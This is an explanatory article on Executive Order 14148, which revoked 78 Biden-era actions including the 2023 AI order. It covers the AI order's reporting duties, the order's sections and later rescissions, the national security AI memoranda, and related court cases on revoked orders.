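# Executive Order 14148: its text, the 78 actions it revoked, and the end of Biden's AI order

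## What is Executive Order 14148, and what was the AI order it revoked?

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14148, "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions", on 20 January 2025, the day his second term began. It revoked 78 orders and memoranda that President Joe Biden had issued over the previous four years. The Federal Register (2025), the US government's official daily journal, published the text on 28 January at volume 90, page 8237 (90 FR 8237).

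One of the 78 revoked actions was Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence" (the Biden AI order). It was the main federal policy on AI at the time. Trump's order revokes it in one line of a long list, which gives its number, date and title.

### What an executive order is, and how a president ends one

An executive order is a numbered, written directive from the president, mainly to federal agencies. The Constitution does not mention such orders, and no statute gives the president a general power to issue them. *Executive Orders*, a Congressional Research Service report (Richards, 2021), explains that the power nonetheless counts as an inherent part of the presidency. A particular order has legal force only if it rests on the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution or on power delegated by Congress.

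An executive order stays in force after the president who signed it leaves office, until a court strikes it down or someone with the authority to do so changes or revokes it. A sitting president can change or revoke it with a new order at once, for any reason, and without consulting Congress or the courts. The main exception is an order whose content Congress has since written into a statute, which it had not done with Biden's AI order. Shepardson (2025) reported for Reuters, in *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks*, that Biden issued the order while lawmakers were failing to pass AI legislation.

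Richards gives an example of presidents repeatedly reversing each other's orders. In April 1992, George H. W. Bush ordered that most federal contractors post a notice telling workers they need not join a union. Bill Clinton revoked the order in February 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's revocation in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked George W. Bush's order in January 2009.

When a president revokes an executive order, officials no longer have to follow it, and unfinished work stops unless they have some other ground for continuing it. But the revocation does not undo what they did while the order was in force. This matters most for regulations, which get their legal force from the statutes under which agencies issued them. To repeal a regulation, an agency normally has to publish a proposal, take public comments and give reasons.

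### What the Biden AI order contained

*Executive Order 14110* (2023) fills 36 pages in the Federal Register. It opens with eight principles, covering matters from security and competition to workers' rights and privacy, and then assigns tasks to agencies, most with deadlines. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, counts over 100 requirements.

Section 4.2 had the most bite for private companies. Biden there directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The definition covers models that

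- learn from broad data and have at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model);
- work across a wide range of contexts;
- perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

Its examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A company with such a model had to report its current and planned training, who held the model's weights, and how it protected both the training and the weights. It also had to report the results of its red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behavior.

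It is hard to tell before training which models a definition like that will cover, so the order also set a measurable threshold, which applied until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions. The reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data consisted primarily of biological sequences. Owners also had to report any computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second in a single data center with fast internal networking, including its location and total computing power. At exactly that capacity, a cluster would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10²⁶ operations. Real training runs would take longer because they don't reach the hardware's theoretical maximum.

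The authority to demand this information came from the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era statute that lets the president collect information from companies to study how well US industry can support the national defense. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent the companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. In September it proposed a standing rule, published for comment in the Federal Register (2024). Every quarter, companies would have to notify the bureau of any training run or cluster above the thresholds that they planned for the next six months, then answer its questions within 30 days. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies were over the thresholds at the time, and noted that the threshold for models exceeded "all or virtually all models in use".

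Section 4.2 required reports "on an ongoing basis", including on planned training, so the government would probably have heard of a covered model well before the public did. It did not make release a deadline for sharing test results, though news reports, including Shepardson's, often described it that way. It also required no license and gave no official the power to stop a training run or hold back a product.

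Biden's order assigned most of the standards work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Section 4.1 gave NIST 270 days to produce a generative AI companion to its AI Risk Management Framework, a second companion on secure software development, and procedures for red-team testing. NIST also had to start work on benchmarks for auditing what models can do, with an emphasis on harmful capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. These were guidelines for developers, but once NIST had published its red-teaming guidance, the reporting duty would require companies to report how their models performed in tests based on it. The Department of Energy had the same 270 days to plan tools for evaluating nuclear, biological and chemical threats from AI output.

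Section 10.1 covered the government's own use of AI. It gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, 150 days to issue guidance requiring each agency to appoint a chief AI officer and to follow minimum practices wherever its AI affected people's rights or safety. The practices it listed included checking data quality, looking for discriminatory effects, telling people when AI was in use, and giving them human review of adverse decisions. The section also discouraged agencies from banning generative AI outright, advising them instead to limit access to specific services, as needed, based on specific risk assessments. None of this guidance applied to AI in national security systems.

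### How much agencies had done by January 2025

By the Biden administration's own account, agencies had carried out most of Biden's AI order before it was revoked. On the order's first anniversary, the White House (2024) announced that they had completed on schedule every action due in the first year, "more than one hundred in all". The law firm Wiley repeated that claim in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025), two days after the revocation, and noted that a few deadlines were still to come in 2025.

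Outside checks were narrower. GAO's *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (2024) reviewed 13 selected requirements on management and hiring that were due by the end of March 2024, and found all 13 fully implemented. That is good evidence for the part of the order that agencies could carry out internally, but it has little bearing on the rest.

Researchers at Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI and two partner centers built a line-by-line tracker of the order, comparing the White House's claims with the public evidence they could find. The White House had called the developers' reporting duty implemented in January 2024, but Stanford HAI marked it "in progress". The difference is partly one of definition, since the researchers used that label for any duty that needed continuing action. But they also pointed out that the Commerce Department had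 not disclosed which companies had to comply. They last updated the tracker's implementation status in June 2024, before NIST's main deadline in late July, so it can't be used to confirm or refute the total that the White House announced in October.

The great majority of the tasks with deadlines appear to have been finished, though the most complete count came from the people who had set the tasks.

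### What the revocation stopped and what it left standing

The clearest loss was the reporting duty. Proposed rulemaking and the submission of safety test results both halted as of 20 January, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Defense Production Act did not change, and neither did the 2012 order that had delegated the president's powers under it to the Commerce Department. The department could therefore in principle have kept sending surveys, but it no longer had an instruction to do so, and Trump plainly did not want it done. A general freeze on new regulations, which he ordered the same day, also held up the proposed quarterly rule.

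Revoking the order could not undo finished reports. The Commerce Department had published a study with policy recommendations on powerful models whose weights are widely available, and anyone could still read and use it.

Published guidance also stays in place until someone withdraws it, but withdrawing it is easy. Under the Biden AI order, OMB had issued M-24-10 in March 2024, on how agencies use AI, and M-24-18 that October, on how they buy it. Wiley's lawyers told clients on 22 January 2025 that the fate of both memoranda was uncertain. According to GAO, OMB later issued two new memoranda on the same subjects. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, expected finished documents such as NIST's generative AI companion to stay in place unless the new administration had specific objections.

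Rules made under a statute were harder to remove. The Department of Health and Human Services had finalized a civil rights regulation requiring health care providers and other covered bodies to identify and mitigate discrimination when they use AI to support decisions about care. The White House counted the regulation among the AI order's results, but its legal authority comes from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, so Trump's revocation of the order on 20 January did not change it.

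Revoking the AI order did not cancel contracts or similar agreements, which remain subject to their own terms. These included agreements that the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, had signed with two leading developers to test major new models before deployment.

Trump's own orders show that the revocation did not itself undo the work agencies had already done. In Executive Order 14148, he told two White House directors to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend it as appropriate. Three days later he signed a second order, which the Federal Register (2025) published on 31 January, requiring a similar review specifically of actions taken under the Biden AI order. There would have been nothing to review if the revocation had already undone those actions.

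Observers disagreed about how much had been lost. Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, thought little had been. "The executive order's work is completed, whether or not it's rescinded," she said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety*. Agencies had written their reports and recommendations, and companies, states and the agencies could build on them. In a statement to the trade publication MeriTalk, she added that the work largely matched Trump's first-term AI priorities.

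Other accounts emphasized what the revocation ended. Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) led with the immediate halt to safety and transparency requirements for developers. Axios (2025) and Fortune (2025) both reported that much of the order had already been carried out, and both singled out the end of developers' duty to share information. Frazier (2025), in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order*, described the revocation as reversing the creation of infrastructure for testing the most advanced models. That overstated the effect as of 20 January, when the AI Safety Institute was still in place. Its formal charter was a separate national security memorandum of October 2024, which Trump had put under review but not revoked.

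Reeve Givens was right about the tasks that had an end date. The reporting duty had none, and most of its value was still to come, because nearly every model in use in 2024 fell below its threshold and it would have applied mostly to models that companies had not yet built. It is hard to judge how useful the reports were before the revocation, because the exchanges were confidential and little is publicly known about how they worked. In 2026 Trump issued his own order on the subject, which NDTV covered in *Trump Signs Order Giving Government Access To AI Models Before Release*.

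## What does each section of the order say?

*Executive Order 14148* (2025) has four sections and, excluding its list of revoked actions, fewer than 600 words. Trump gives his reasons in section 1, revokes the 78 actions in section 2, and instructs agencies and White House advisers in section 3. Section 4 consists of standard legal clauses.

### Section 1: Trump's reasons

Trump opens by accusing the Biden administration of embedding "deeply unpopular, inflationary, illegal, and radical practices" in every federal agency and office. He writes that diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) had corrupted American institutions by replacing hard work, merit and equality with a "preferential hierarchy". He says "orders to open the borders" endangered Americans and drained federal, state and local resources, and he blames "climate extremism" for inflation and for overburdening businesses with regulation.

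The order's stated aim is to "restore common sense to the Federal Government" and "unleash the potential of the ...". Trump calls the revocations the first of many steps.

None of this concerns AI. The words "artificial intelligence" occur once in the document, in section 2, as part of the title of Biden's order. The word "harmful" also occurs only once, in the title of Trump's order, where it describes all 78 actions. Trump therefore calls Biden's AI order harmful without explaining why.

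The three complaints fit Biden's AI order only if they are stretched. Biden had told agencies to look for discriminatory effects in their AI systems, which Trump may have regarded as DEI, and the reporting duty put a burden on a few companies. But Trump makes neither connection in the text, and his sentence about overburdened businesses is about climate policy. The complaints also fit poorly with several other orders on the list, which set out who takes charge of a department when its top posts are vacant and have no obvious link to DEI, borders or climate.

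The lack of an explanation has no legal effect, but readers have to look to other sources for Trump's reasons for ending Biden's AI policy, mainly his campaign and an order he signed three days later.

### Section 2: the revocation

A single sentence revokes all the actions, "The following executive actions are hereby revoked", and is followed by a list that identifies each one by its date and title, and by its number if it has one. Trump makes no separate finding about any of them.

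"Hereby" means that the revocations took effect when Trump signed the order, eight days before the Federal Register published it. He set no later date for any item, gave agencies no period to wind up their work, and included no transition rule for duties already under way. A company that had half-finished a safety report for the Commerce Department on 20 January could not tell from the text whether to send it.

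Biden's AI order had also amended Executive Order 13694 of April 2015, in which Barack Obama declared a national emergency over malicious cyber activity. Declaring an emergency gives the president special powers, such as imposing sanctions, and requires him to report on it to Congress. On 17 March 2025 Trump therefore wrote to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, that he had revoked the AI order and that the emergency remained in effect. Congress printed his letter together with the order as *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The letter gives no reason for revoking the AI order either.

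### Section 3: the instructions

**Clause 3(a)** requires the head of every agency to take "immediate steps to end Federal implementation of unlawful and radical DEI ideology". Its stated purpose is "To effectuate the revocations described in section 2", which would cover the whole list, but DEI is the only subject it mentions. The order doesn't define DEI or make clear whether agencies must end only the DEI programs that are unlawful or whether Trump regarded all of them as unlawful.

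This is the only clause in section 3 addressed to agencies, so the order gives them an immediate instruction only on DEI. The Commerce Department and the other agencies working under Biden's AI order lost their assignments on 20 January, but Trump's order did not tell them what to do with the work they had already produced and left that to White House officials.

**Clause 3(b)** requires the directors of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council, the White House bodies that coordinate domestic and economic policy, to review everything the government did under the revoked directives and "take necessary steps to rescind, replace, or amend such actions as appropriate". The review has no deadline, and "as appropriate" is the only standard for these decisions. The directors also had 45 days, until 6 March 2025, to send Trump a list of further Biden directives to rescind and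 a list of replacements that would "increase American prosperity". Trump did not require anyone to publish either list.

The review was the part that mattered for AI because it covered the guidance and reports that agencies had produced under Biden's order. The two directors could not repeal an agency's regulations themselves, so "necessary steps" would often have meant getting an agency to act. Trump soon added a more specific test for AI. In his order of 23 January, he told advisers to look for actions that conflicted with his new AI policy, as The National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain* explains.

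**Clause 3(c)** concerns national security memoranda (NSMs), the Biden administration's name for presidential directives on national security. Trump told the National Security Advisor to immediately begin reviewing every NSM issued between 20 January 2021 and 20 January 2025 for "harm to national security, domestic resilience, and American values". The advisor had the same 45 days to recommend which ones to rescind but, unlike the two directors in clause 3(b), was not told to rescind anything.

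The Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that collects presidential directives, lists 20 of Biden's memoranda. Their subjects include nuclear weapons testing, illegal fishing and Antarctica. Several numbers are missing from the series, presumably because some memoranda are secret. Like executive orders, these memoranda remain in effect after the president who signed them leaves office, so starting a review did not change them.

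### Section 4: the standard clauses

The last section limits what the rest of the order can do:

- *Agencies keep their legal powers.* If Congress has given a power or a duty to an agency, the order doesn't take it away. The same clause protects the role of the Office of Management and Budget in budgets, administration and proposals for legislation.
- *Law and money come first.* Officials must carry out the order "consistent with applicable law" and only with funds that are available. An agency can't cite the order as an excuse for breaking a statute, or for spending money that Congress has not provided.
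- *Nobody can sue to enforce the order.* The text creates no "right or benefit" that a person could enforce in court against the government or its staff. If the directors had never finished their review, for example, a company could not have used the order to make them do it. Rights that people already have under a statute or the Constitution are a separate matter, and they could still sue over those.

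These clauses are standard wording, not written specifically for AI or any other item on the list. Trump used the same ones in his next rescission order, in March 2025, and again in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), his later directive on AI in national security. Although NSPM-11 is a memorandum, two of its closing clauses begin with "This order".

### The second round of rescissions

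Trump signed *Executive Order 14236* (2025) on 14 March 2025, eight days after the 45-day deadline. The Federal Register published it on 20 March as *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). In its first section, he states that he rescinded 78 orders and memoranda in January.

The new order added 18 more, lettered (a) to (r). George Mason University's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions, Executive Order 14236* (2025) also counts 18. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the signing gives 19, but the order's text doesn't support that. Six of the 18 are executive orders, and the rest are memoranda and other presidential decisions. Trump ended a higher minimum wage for federal contractors, a program to promote biotechnology, and several uses of the Defense Production Act for products such as solar panels and heat pumps. None of the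 18 is about AI.

Clause 3(b) probably contributed to this second list. In the new order, Trump recalls that he told his domestic, economic and national security advisers to compile lists of further directives to rescind, then says that these rescissions are necessary. He doesn't say which adviser proposed which item, or whether he accepted all their proposals.

### What happened to the national security memoranda

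At least six of Biden's memoranda have ended since the review in clause 3(c) began:

| Memorandum | Subject | Ended by | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NSM-20 | Conditions on US arms for other countries | Reported order of the National Security Advisor | 21 February 2025 |
| NSM-3 | Foreign policy and national security workforce | Executive Order 14236 | 14 March 2025 |
| NSM-4 | Human rights of LGBTQI people abroad | Executive Order 14236 | 14 March 2025 |
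| NSM-18 | Policy on conventional arms transfers | Executive Order 14236 | 14 March 2025 |
| NSM-25 | AI in national security | NSPM-11 | 5 June 2026 |
| NSM-8 | Cybersecurity of national security systems | NSPM-12 | 12 June 2026 |

Executive Order 14236 describes the human rights directive only as a presidential memorandum, but the directive's date and title match those of NSM-4 on the federation's list.

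The evidence that NSM-20 was repealed is weaker than for the others. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, The Washington Post cited an order by Michael Waltz, then National Security Advisor. Reuters could not confirm that the order existed, although two US officials and another source said they had been told of the repeal. If Waltz issued it, he did more than make the recommendation required by clause 3(c), presumably with Trump's approval.

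NSM-25 is the one that concerns AI. Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) on 24 October 2024. According to its first sentence, it fulfills subsection 4.8 of his AI order. It therefore came under both reviews, as an action taken under a revoked order and as a national security memorandum. Biden used it to tell defense and intelligence agencies to use AI more, with safeguards for human rights and privacy. He also made the AI Safety Institute the government's main contact for voluntary tests of the most advanced models, covering risks such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and systems acting autonomously.

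The memorandum stayed in force after the 45 days passed. In April 2025 Brianna Rosen, the host of Just Security's *Trump's AI Strategy Takes Shape*, described it as "still in place". Her guest Joshua Geltzer, a former legal adviser to Biden's National Security Council, said that the review ordered on Trump's first day presumably covered the memorandum, and that people would have to "wait and see" what came of the review.

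On 5 June 2026, fifteen months after the deadline for the 2025 review, Trump signed NSPM-11, which "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 and its associated guidance. This time Trump gave reasons that were about AI, writing that previous administrations had slowed its adoption with "undue bureaucracy" and had allowed "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". The accompanying White House *Fact Sheet* added a complaint about "ideological mandates". Neither document mentions the 2025 review.

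Outside experts pointed to a more recent cause. Earlier in 2026, the AI company Anthropic had refused to drop two limits in its Pentagon contract, which barred using its model for lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk. In NSPM-11, Trump told agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on, and to end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against the new policy. Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, said in Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* that there was "absolutely no question" the memorandum came from that dispute. His explanation fits the memorandum's contract provisions well. The review could still have played a part in the decision to drop NSM-25, but only the order of events is known,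 and there is no evidence that it did.

How much the replacement changed is also disputed. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, by Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who helped write the Biden-era policies, found "more continuity than change". Trump kept the emphasis on testing and on holding commanders responsible for how they use AI. EPIC, a privacy group, objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that he paid only "lip service" to civil liberties and gave agencies little guidance on how to protect them. That was a fair description of the text when he signed it. NSPM-11 requires agencies to respect constitutional rights and privacy law, but it left the detailed rules to a policy that officials had 90 days to write. The guidance associated with NSM-25 lapsed immediately.

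## Which 78 actions does it revoke, and where is the AI order among them?

Section 2 letters the revoked actions from (a) to (z), (aa) to (zz), and (aaa) to (zzz), three runs of 26 that total 78. The law firm Winston & Strawn's note *Executive Order 14148 Impact on Sanctions and Trade* divides them into 67 executive orders and 11 presidential memoranda, and the text that the White House sent to Congress in March 2025 supports that count.

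| Signed by Biden in | Items | Letters | Executive orders | Memoranda |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 45 | (a) to (ss) | 45 | 0 |
| 2022 | 8 | (tt) to (aaa) | 8 | 0 |
| 2023 | 6 | (bbb) to (ggg) | 5 | 1 |
| 2024 | 2 | (hhh) and (iii) | 2 | 0 |
| January 2025 | 17 | (jjj) to (zzz) | 7 | 10 |
| **Total** | **78** | | **67** | **11** |

More than half of the 78 revoked actions date from Biden's first year, and most of those from its first months. Biden signed 42 executive orders in his first 100 days, according to Ballotpedia's *Summary of Trump's first term executive orders on the administrative state* (2024). Trump's order revoked 31 of them.

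Of the 17 revoked actions from January 2025, 12 only settle who acts for absent officials. On 3 January, Biden signed six orders of succession for bodies such as the Treasury and the Justice Department, and six memoranda naming stand-ins at smaller ones such as the Office of Personnel Management. A new president takes office before the Senate has confirmed most of his nominees, so Trump presumably wanted to choose the temporary heads himself.

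### What the actions were about

Sorting the list by subject takes some judgment, since one order covers both refugees and climate change, for example. Going mainly by the titles, it breaks down roughly like this:

| Subject | Items | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Racial, gender and other equality | 15 | (a) racial equity across the government; (bb) the White House Gender Policy Council |
| Stand-ins for absent officials | 12 | (lll) Justice Department; (mmm) Treasury |
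| Climate, environment and offshore drilling | 11 | (s) the climate crisis; (kk) clean cars and trucks |
| COVID-19 | 8 | (j) a testing board; (m) reopening schools |
| Immigration and refugees | 5 | (v) a task force on reuniting families |
| Foreign policy and sanctions | 4 | (hhh) the West Bank; (xxx) Cuba |
| Regulation and reversals of earlier orders | 4 | (g) federal regulation; (ddd) regulatory review |
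| Federal staff and contractors | 4 | (e) ethics commitments; (o) workforce protections |
| Health care | 3 | (zz) prescription drug costs |
| Policing, prisons and organized crime | 3 | (q) privately operated prisons |
| Science and technology | 3 | (r) the president's science advisers; (ggg) AI |
| Other | 6 | (aa) access to voting; (ee) a commission on the Supreme Court |

By this count, 31 of the 78 revoked actions concern DEI, borders or climate, the three subjects Trump complains about in section 1 of the order. Another eight concern COVID-19, which he doesn't mention there. The remaining 39, half the total, have no common theme.

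### The AI order's place, and the AI orders around it

Biden's AI order is item (ggg), the 59th. It comes between a May 2023 order on moving beyond COVID-19 vaccination requirements for federal workers and a February 2024 order imposing sanctions over violence in the West Bank. The list is in date order, so an item's position doesn't indicate how much Trump cared about it.

Item (ggg) is the only one with artificial intelligence in its title, but another revoked order also included instructions on AI. Item (bbb), *Executive Order 14091* (2023), was mainly about racial equity. In section 4(b), Biden required agencies to design, buy and use AI "in a manner that advances equity". In section 8, he told them to consider ways to consult their civil rights offices about AI systems and to protect the public from "algorithmic discrimination". He defined this as automated systems contributing to unjustified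 different treatment, or unjustified effects, that disfavor people because of race, sex, disability or another legally protected characteristic.

These provisions fit Trump's complaint about DEI far better than the reporting duty for AI developers does. In the AI order, the Biden White House listed Executive Order 14091 among the "important steps" on AI that the administration had already taken. By revoking both orders on 20 January 2025, Trump ended the main AI order and an earlier, narrower attempt to apply civil rights policy to the government's own systems.

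Trump did not revoke a third order, Executive Order 14141 on AI infrastructure, which Biden signed on 14 January 2025, six days before leaving office. It dealt with building AI data centers on federal land. Its late date can't explain the omission, because Trump revoked two memoranda on Cuba that Biden signed the same day and an order from 16 January.

Executive Order 14141 lasted another six months, until Trump revoked it on 23 July 2025 in section 4 of the White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). This time the White House gave a reason, objecting in its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), that Biden's order would have burdened data centers with "pages of DEI and climate requirements". Trump kept the idea of offering federal land to data center developers, so he may have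 left the order in place in January because he wanted a replacement ready first, though this is a guess.

### One emergency survived and another ended

The AI order and the action next to it on the list were both tied to national emergencies, but revoking them had opposite results. Trump explained the difference in two letters to the Speaker of the House on 17 March 2025, eight weeks after he signed Executive Order 14148.

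In the first, he confirmed that the 2015 cyber emergency remained in effect after item (ggg), the AI order, was revoked. In the second, the White House reported that revoking item (hhh), Executive Order 14115, had terminated the emergency over the West Bank.

Whether a revocation ended a national emergency depended on which order had declared it. Biden declared the West Bank emergency in Executive Order 14115, so revoking that order ended the emergency and removed the basis for the sanctions that depended on it. Obama declared the cyber emergency in an order that is not on Trump's list. Biden's AI order had only amended that older order, so revoking the AI order left Obama's declaration in force.

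None of this is apparent from the list, where both items appear under the same words, "executive actions are hereby revoked". In the first letter, Trump confirmed that the 2015 emergency continued, but he did not say whether the 2015 order had reverted to its wording from before Biden amended it.

### Why Trump revoked some orders twice

On the day he signed the list, Trump revoked at least 21 of its items a second time in other orders:

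- Energy: 11 items appear again in Executive Order 14154, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Unleashing American Energy*. It revokes 12 Biden orders, and only the twelfth, on forests, is missing from the list.
- Gender: the White House's *Executive Order 14168* (2025) rescinds five listed orders.
- Immigration: an enforcement order from the White House (2025) revokes four.
- Federal employees: the White House's *Executive Order 14171* (2025) revokes item (o), Biden's order on protecting the federal workforce.

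The Office of Personnel Management's *Guidance on Revocation of EO 14003* notes in a footnote that Trump had also rescinded the workforce order in his "Initial Rescissions".

One revocation in each pair was legally redundant, because an order can be revoked only once. The most likely explanation is that separate teams drafted the orders and each wanted its own to be complete. But the second orders also contain instructions that the list lacks. In Executive Order 14154, Trump abolished the offices that the revoked orders had created and told agencies to end the related contracts as quickly as the law permits. In Executive Order 14168, he dissolved the Gender Policy Council. In Executive Order 14171, he told agencies to stop enforcing rules and policies made under Biden's workforce order. For actions that appear only on the list, any such follow-up depended on the review by Trump's two White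 House directors.

Biden's AI order was in that position for three days, until Trump signed his own AI order on 23 January.

### Does revoking a revocation bring the old order back?

Several of the listed orders had revoked orders from Trump's first term. Ballotpedia counts 14 Trump orders on the running of government that Biden ended through five orders in his first five months. The clearest case is item (g), Executive Order 13992. According to McGahn's *White House Revokes Prior Administration's Regulatory Reform Executive Orders*, it revoked six Trump orders on regulation, including one that had required agencies to repeal two regulations for every new one. The titles of items (z) and (gg) both refer to the revocation of "Certain Presidential Actions".

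Trump did not specify in the order whether he intended ending item (g) to revive what that item had revoked. If it did, agencies were back under the two-for-one rule on the afternoon of 20 January 2025. Otherwise, he had only cleared the way for a new rule. Under section 108 of title 1 of the US Code, repealing a repeal does not revive the original law unless Congress expressly provides for it, but that section covers acts of Congress, not executive orders.

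The best authority for revival is *League of Conservation Voters v. Biden* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Alaska. In 2017 Trump revoked Obama's bans on new oil and gas leasing in parts of the Arctic and Atlantic Oceans. Biden revoked Trump's 2017 order through Executive Order 13990, which is item (f) on the list. Judge Sharon Gleason wrote that by rescinding Biden's order, Trump had caused his 2017 revocations "to come back into effect".

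Her statement is plain, but she did not need it to decide the case. Environmental groups had asked her to reinstate her 2019 judgment against the 2017 order. She refused because the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above her, had thrown out that judgment as moot in 2021, and she could not reopen what it had decided. The government's lawyers also disagreed with her account, arguing that the 2025 order, not the 2017 one, now removed Obama's bans. That reading works at least for the Arctic, where Biden had reinstated Obama's bans, because revoking Biden's order could undo the reinstatement without reviving anything.

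The Ninth Circuit's 2021 decision gives revival a little more support. The judges reasoned that once Biden revoked the 2017 order, the contested areas in the Chukchi Sea, the Beaufort Sea and the Atlantic would be closed again. Gleason later described Biden's order as having reinstated the Arctic bans, so the Atlantic ban apparently returned simply because the order that had revoked it was gone. But all the parties agreed that the case was moot, so nobody tested this.

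Presidents have mostly not relied on revocation alone to restore an earlier order. When Biden used Executive Order 14091 to revoke a Trump order on the location of federal buildings, he added that two older orders "are reinstated as they were" before Trump amended them. Item (o), Biden's order on the federal workforce, had revoked Trump's 2020 order creating Schedule F, a category of federal jobs with weaker protection against dismissal. On 20 January 2025, Trump declared the Schedule F order "immediately reinstated with full force and effect" in Executive Order 14171. He also amended it, so he would have needed a new order anyway. The same Biden order had also revoked three 2018 Trump orders on unions and dismissals, which Executive Order 14171 does not mention. Whether those returned depends on the unsettled question of whether revoking a revocation restores the original order.

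Sanctions on the International Criminal Court raised the same question. Trump declared an emergency over the court in 2020, Biden terminated it in 2021 in the order now listed as item (dd), and Trump then revoked Biden's order. A writer for Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site, concluded that this revived the 2020 order. But on 6 February 2025, *EO 14203* (Trump, 2025) declared a new emergency over the court. Trump may have wanted an updated text, since the new order names Israel among the allies it protects, but he would hardly have needed to declare a new emergency if he was confident that the old one was back in force.

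The list contains a good argument against automatic revival. Item (fff), the AI order's other neighbor, is the order in which Biden ended his own COVID-19 vaccination mandate for federal workers. If revoking a revocation always restored the original order, Trump would have reinstated the mandate, which he certainly did not intend. One can avoid that result by asking what the president intended in each case, but then revival is no longer automatic. The law is unsettled, and the safer assumption is that an old order stays revoked unless a president expressly reinstates it.

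### The offshore drilling cases

Items (vvv) and (www) led to a different dispute, about whether Trump had the power to revoke them. These two memoranda, which Biden issued on 6 January 2025, closed large parts of the outer continental shelf (the federally controlled seabed off the coasts) to new oil and gas leasing, with no end date. One covered waters off Alaska, and the other covered the East Coast, the West Coast and the eastern Gulf of Mexico.

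Biden withdrew the offshore areas under section 12(a) of the Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act of 1953, which provides that a president "may, from time to time, withdraw" unleased areas. The act does not say that a president may reopen them, and environmental groups argue that only Congress can. Their argument depends on the wording of that one statute, so it gives no reason to doubt the revocation of Biden's AI order.

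Five states and two industry groups, including the American Petroleum Institute, sued in Louisiana over Biden's memoranda on 17 January 2025. Trump revoked both memoranda three days later. Environmental groups that had joined the case to defend the bans argued that there was nothing left to decide, but Judge James Cain let the case continue. He accepted that the revocation had repaired the harm "for the time being", but said the harm could recur whenever the administration or the political pressure changed.

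On 2 October 2025, in *Louisiana v. Biden*, Judge Cain of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana declared the two memoranda unlawful. He read "from time to time" as implying that presidents can revisit a withdrawal. He found support in past practice, such as George W. Bush's changes to his predecessors' withdrawals and Bill Clinton's acknowledgment that a later president could revoke some of his. On his reading, an indefinite ban exceeds section 12(a) to the extent that it would stop or deter a later president from changing it. He did not rule on the states' broader argument that section 12(a) itself violates the Constitution.

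His reasoning supports Trump's revocation, but he was not ruling on it. The Justice Department, by then under Trump, agreed that Biden had gone too far, so only the environmental groups were left to defend the memoranda.

A coalition of environmental groups challenged Trump's revocation directly in February 2025, in *Northern Alaska Environmental Center v. Trump*. The case went to Judge Gleason of the U.S. District Court for the District of Alaska, who had held in 2019 that a president cannot undo a withdrawal. She dismissed the case on 24 August 2026 without reaching that question, because the groups had not shown that harm to them was imminent.

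The government had filed a statement from a senior offshore energy official that companies had no pending applications to explore for oil and gas on the federal shelf outside the western and central Gulf. The Interior Department was preparing a new leasing program that could include areas Biden had closed, but had not approved it. Gleason thought the government probably planned to allow drilling in at least some of those areas, but she could "only speculate" about whether it would offer any for leasing.

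She dismissed the case without prejudice, which allows the groups to sue again. Their lawyer, George Torgun of Earthjustice, said they would do so "if and when any offshore activities are on the horizon" (Farah, 2026, *Trump's offshore drilling revival survives early court challenge*). No court has yet ruled on whether Trump could lawfully revoke the two memoranda.

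## How did a campaign promise become part of the first order signed?

### The promise in Iowa

Trump first made the promise at a rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, on 2 December 2023, 33 days after Biden signed his AI order. He was campaigning for the Iowa caucuses, the first contest for the Republican nomination. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI*, he promised to cancel the order and to outlaw AI censorship of Americans' speech on "day one".

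His argument was about censorship. Early in the speech (*Donald Trump Holds a Campaign Rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa*, Trump, 2023), he accused Biden and his allies of trying to "crush free speech". Later he said, as quoted by The Post Millennial, a conservative site, that Biden's Homeland Security Secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, had admitted that week to "weaponizing artificial intelligence to target American citizens for political speech".

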